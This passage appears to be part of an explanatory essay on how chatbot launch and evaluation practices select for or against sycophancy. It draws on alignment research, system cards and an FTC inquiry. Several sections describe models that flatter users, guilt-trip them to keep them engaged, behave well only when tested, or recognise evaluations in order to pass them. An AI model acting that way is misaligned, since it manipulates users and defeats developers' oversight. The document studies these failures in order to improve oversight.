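A launch process can also make user-influencing behavior rarer. If a company measures how often each candidate model flatters people and rejects the worst ones, it selects against flattery through the same mechanism that otherwise favors it. It could instead train the model to score well on that measurement. Researchers have compared these options mainly for a more serious problem, AI systems whose goals differ from those their developers intended, but most of the reasoning also applies to flattery.

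### Rejecting models or training against the test

In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, MacDermott (2025) imagines developers who have a list of ideas for training an aligned AI, meaning one with the goals they intended. Only 10% of the ideas work. The developers have a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail, but a misaligned model that fails needs only a small change to its weights to pass.

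If the developers penalize failure during training, the small change is the easiest way for a misaligned model to avoid the penalty. Nearly every model then passes, so passing is almost no evidence of alignment, and the chance that the finished model is aligned stays at about 10%. MacDermott calls this probable rather than certain because nobody knows exactly which path training would take.

Now suppose the developers test only finished models. If a model fails, they throw it away, pick another idea at random and start again. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a model that passes is aligned:

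$$\frac{P(\text{aligned} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{misaligned} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{0.1}{0.9} \times \frac{0.9}{0.1} = 1$$

A 50% chance is five times the chance from training against the test. 18% of models pass, so the developers train between five and six models on average for each success, and the test applies about 2.5 bits of selection. Misaligned models don't get any better at passing, because the developers don't use the discarded models to train the next one.

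A sycophancy test with a fixed set of prompts has the same weakness. Training against it might teach a chatbot to answer those prompts bluntly while it still flatters someone who has spent an hour discussing their novel.

MacDermott concedes that rejection helps little when good models are rare and tests are poor. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass, a model that passes has a 2% chance of being aligned. MacDermott adds that a few decent, independent tests could be as good as one very good test. With two tests like the one in the main example, the chance that a passing model is aligned rises from 50% to 90%.

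### How retries wear the advantage away

The 50% figure requires every retry to be a fresh draw, but engineers whose model fails a test may adjust it and test it again. Suppose their adjustments change only which test questions the model happens to get wrong, and leave its tendency to flatter as it was. If 10% of models are good to begin with and the engineers allow up to k attempts, the odds that a model that passes is good are

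$$\frac{0.1}{0.9} \times \frac{1 - 0.1^k}{1 - 0.9^k}$$

| Attempts allowed | Good models that pass | Bad models that pass | Chance that a passing model is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 99% | 19% | 37% |
| 5 | almost 100% | 41% | 21% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 65% | 15% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 88% | 11% |

After 20 attempts the test is nearly useless, even though nobody has trained against it. Real development is probably somewhere between this and starting fresh each time. MacDermott acknowledges that developers use earlier scores to decide what to try next, but notes that this causes much less overfitting in ordinary machine learning than training on the test does.

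New ideas don't fully solve the problem either, because they tend to succeed or fail together. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, points out that the same community produces all the ideas, so each failure is evidence against the rest. Suppose there is a 50% chance that none of the ideas work and a 50% chance that 20% do. A model that passes on the first attempt has a 50% chance of being good. If it passes after five failures, the chance is 34%, and after ten it is 19%.

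The reply also disputes that rejecting models that fail a test is always better than training against it. Training against a test makes the test less informative, but it can also produce more good models. If it raised the share of good models from 10% to 60% and made the test useless, the result would still beat MacDermott's 50%. Few companies can afford to discard five expensive training runs for each one they keep.

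Anthropic has reported a case where training on a measured failure seems to have worked. It found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people asked Claude for guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. It made synthetic training data based on the situations where Claude was most likely to give in. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic in relationship conversations half as often as Opus 4.6. It also improved on other subjects, which suggests that the training generalized beyond the specific cases. A company can therefore reasonably train against flattery using one measure and keep a different one for the launch decision.

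### What a launch test favors

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) try to predict which motives an AI will end up with. They treat the AI as a collection of cognitive patterns, computations inside the model that influence its actions in some contexts. A pattern gains influence if the behavior it causes gets it reinforced in training or deployed by developers. Patterns that make the AI pursue something correlated with being selected therefore tend to gain influence.

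Tests that developers keep out of training can screen out unwanted patterns, because behavior that earns reward in training can get the model rejected at launch. But a model whose goal is to be deployed, either for its own sake or to pursue another goal later, would try to look good in the test. A model with separate habits for different contexts can also pass, without any planning.

The patchwork is the more likely problem for a chatbot's flattery. Suppose a company rejects candidates that flatter in a sycophancy test, then chooses among the rest by retention. If flattery brings people back, this process favors a candidate that answers bluntly in the test but flatters real users. A candidate can pass without recognizing the test, since it may influence people in a way the test doesn't measure, such as by hinting, when they say goodbye, that it has one more thing to say.

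Mallen and Shlegeris also warn that developers who keep seeing bad results may train the model on close variants of their tests. The model could then learn to behave well only in tests, or to notice when it is being tested, and they think this happened to some extent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In its system card (a report on a model's tests and risks) for the later Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says that the model appears largely able to distinguish tests from real use internally, although this has had only modest effects on its behavior so far.

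Developers can avoid part of this problem by counting how often sycophancy occurs in real conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* reports that in early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users with GPT-5 than with the previous model. Developers can use such counts in A/B tests to select against flattery.

### A veto compared with fewer candidates

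Suppose the company in the earlier example with eight candidates first rejects the four that most often make users feel guilty when they say goodbye, then chooses among the rest by retention. The table compares this veto with testing fewer candidates.

| Launch rule | Winner's use of guilt | Gain in true retention |
|---|---|---|
| Best of eight on retention | 25% | 0.61 points |
| Best of two on retention | 22% | 0.24 points |
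| Veto on four of eight, then best on retention | 14% | 0.27 points |
| The same veto with a poor evaluation | 19% | 0.36 points |
| Random choice | 20% | 0 |

The veto and the smaller launch give up about the same amount of retention, but only the veto brings guilt well below the average. Testing fewer candidates weakens selection for everything, including better explanations and fewer errors. It also doesn't remove habits that every candidate learned in training, and a company can undo its effect by doing more of the selection offline.

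A veto works well when its evaluation is accurate, because it selects against guilt directly, while selecting on retention favors guilt only through a weak correlation. The poor evaluation in the table has a correlation of 0.5 with how candidates treat real users, and a veto based on it does little more than cancel the effect of selecting on retention.

Evaluations can be poor because they stop too early. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compares chatbot personas by counting how often each first abandons an answer at each turn. At the first turn counted, a strongly sycophantic persona abandoned its answer 1,269 times and an objective one 714 times. At the next turn the counts were 1,459 and 209, so a second round of questions separated the two far better.

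Test results can also go out of date. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) repeated a test of how chatbots respond to delusional users, about two months after the test's creators ran it. GPT-4o, accessed through the programming interface (API), behaved much as before, but GPT-5's results had reversed. Developers should test the chatbot in the form people use, because *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports differences between models' replies in the chat interface and through the default API.

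A veto can also make a chatbot unpleasant. Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than its predecessor but gave slightly more of what Anthropic calls "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. A company that vetoes only flattery will tend to get more of these responses, so it needs to measure both.

### Changing what the company knows or counts

A company could keep a fixed record of every variant it tries, including the losers, with each one's retention and rate of flattery. The record would let analysts estimate the correlation between flattery and retention, correct for the winner's curse, and recognize a model that passed a test only after ten failures, though it wouldn't change any launch by itself. It would take little effort to keep, but it could become evidence in a lawsuit, which gives staff a reason to leave things out. It would also be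 misleading if it listed only the variants in A/B tests and omitted checkpoints discarded offline.

Long-running holdout groups can reveal effects that a launch test misses. The company withholds a change from a random group of users for months or years and compares them with everyone else, as Facebook did in its two-year experiment with its quality measures. For a chatbot, holding people on an old model means paying to run it and denying them improvements, including safer behavior. ChatGPT's models also change within months, so withholding a single feature, such as a warmer system prompt, may be more practical. Even a two-year holdout would mislead a company that measured only activity, because a chatbot that made people dependent on it would look like a success.

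Cheng and colleagues collected ratings right after a chat. As another measure of success, developers could survey users several weeks later about whether the chatbot's advice had turned out well, or whether they were glad they had spent the time. Such surveys are slow, and many people won't answer, especially those who have stopped using the product.

The answers could also miss the people whom flattery affects most. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who spotted ChatGPT's flattery by its superlatives, compared its responses with those of other chatbots, or asked again while pretending to be someone else. Some took its closing remarks as an attempt to maximize engagement. But a user who never becomes suspicious may sincerely report being satisfied.

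The most direct measure is to keep engagement out of the launch decision. The company would then lose a useful warning, since people also leave when an update makes a chatbot worse. Engagement could still affect the choice through thumbs ratings, offline scores from models trained on user behavior, or staff who know the company's growth target. A milder rule would use engagement data only to catch large drops in engagement. If it blocked a launch only when the drop was statistically significant, it would usually approve the successor in the earlier example that doesn't use guilt.

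### What developers changed after April 2025

After withdrawing HH, OpenAI said it would explicitly approve a model's behavior before each launch. Hallucination, deception, unreliability or personality problems could block a release, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. The company also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes run an "alpha" phase in which interested users could try a model early. People who volunteer for an alpha are probably more enthusiastic than most users, so testing with them may not reveal how a model affects lonely or vulnerable users.

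In October 2025, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that it was adding emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models. The test, described in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, checks for replies that break the company's rules on unhealthy dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT. In December, OpenAI reported scores of 0.785 for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 0.955 for GPT-5.2 Thinking, where 1 means that no reply broke the rules.

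OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update to ChatGPT, shows how the company now weighs such results. In deliberately difficult long conversations with simulated users, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the self-harm rules in 9.9% of replies, up from 3.3% for the previous default model. The increase was statistically significant, but OpenAI launched the model anyway. It said that tests on real users had shown no increase in bad replies about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance, and that it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

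As in April 2025, OpenAI gave live results more weight than an earlier warning. The live evidence was better this time because OpenAI looked for harmful replies instead of relying on signs that users liked the model. But few conversations involve self-harm, so a live test needs a great many users to detect an increase, and the card doesn't give the size of the test.

In the same simulations, replies that broke the emotional-reliance rules rose from 1.1% to 3.9%, which OpenAI didn't count as a significant regression. Earlier in 2026 they had risen from 1.3% to 3.5% between two other models, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* system card also calls that regression not statistically significant. The rate fell back to about 1% between the two increases, so it didn't rise steadily. But a company that blocks only significant regressions can miss a threefold increase if its evaluation is small. The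 August card has no section on sycophancy.

OpenAI has adopted a stricter rule for other risks. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment evaluations that a model must pass before staff can use it widely inside the company. OpenAI introduced these evaluations because of the model's hacking ability. The card lists emotional reliance separately, among the tests for users under 18.

Anthropic includes user wellbeing in its standard evaluations, and its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports mixed results compared with Mythos 5 across the full set of evaluations. When Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models in some respects, Anthropic largely dealt with the problem by changing the system prompt on its website. Changing the prompt is quicker than training a new model, but it doesn't protect people who use the model through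 another company's product with a different prompt.

### What the Federal Trade Commission asked

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI to answer questions about AI companions. The agency's definition of a companion includes any generative AI program that can imitate human conversation, for example by offering emotional support, advice or entertainment, so it isn't limited to apps with fictional characters.

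The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) covers selection as well as training. Companies must describe how they trained and tested their models, along with any research into how the product affects the frequency or length of chats or overall engagement. The FTC's definition of research explicitly includes A/B tests. For each study, companies must give the dates, the number and ages of the subjects, the findings and any recommendations.

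The FTC also asks about launch decisions. For each deployed version that a company assessed for harm, it wants the main metrics and thresholds, the safeguards the company considered and rejected, and the job title of whoever approved the release. It requests documents about harms that employees had raised, which could include the messages in which OpenAI's staff discussed HH's sycophancy.

Companies must also report features and practices that "did or are likely to" increase the frequency or length of chats, even if nobody designed them to do so. The requirement therefore covers cases where a company selects a clingy chatbot for launch because of its retention figures, without deciding to make it clingy.

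The FTC doesn't directly ask how many candidate models companies considered for each launch or how the rejected ones behaved. Investigators could work out part of this from the A/B tests, but its order doesn't clearly require companies to list every checkpoint they discarded offline.

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that studies of this kind often take years to produce a public report, so the public may not see the answers for some time. The FTC will publish confidential business information only in aggregate or anonymous form.
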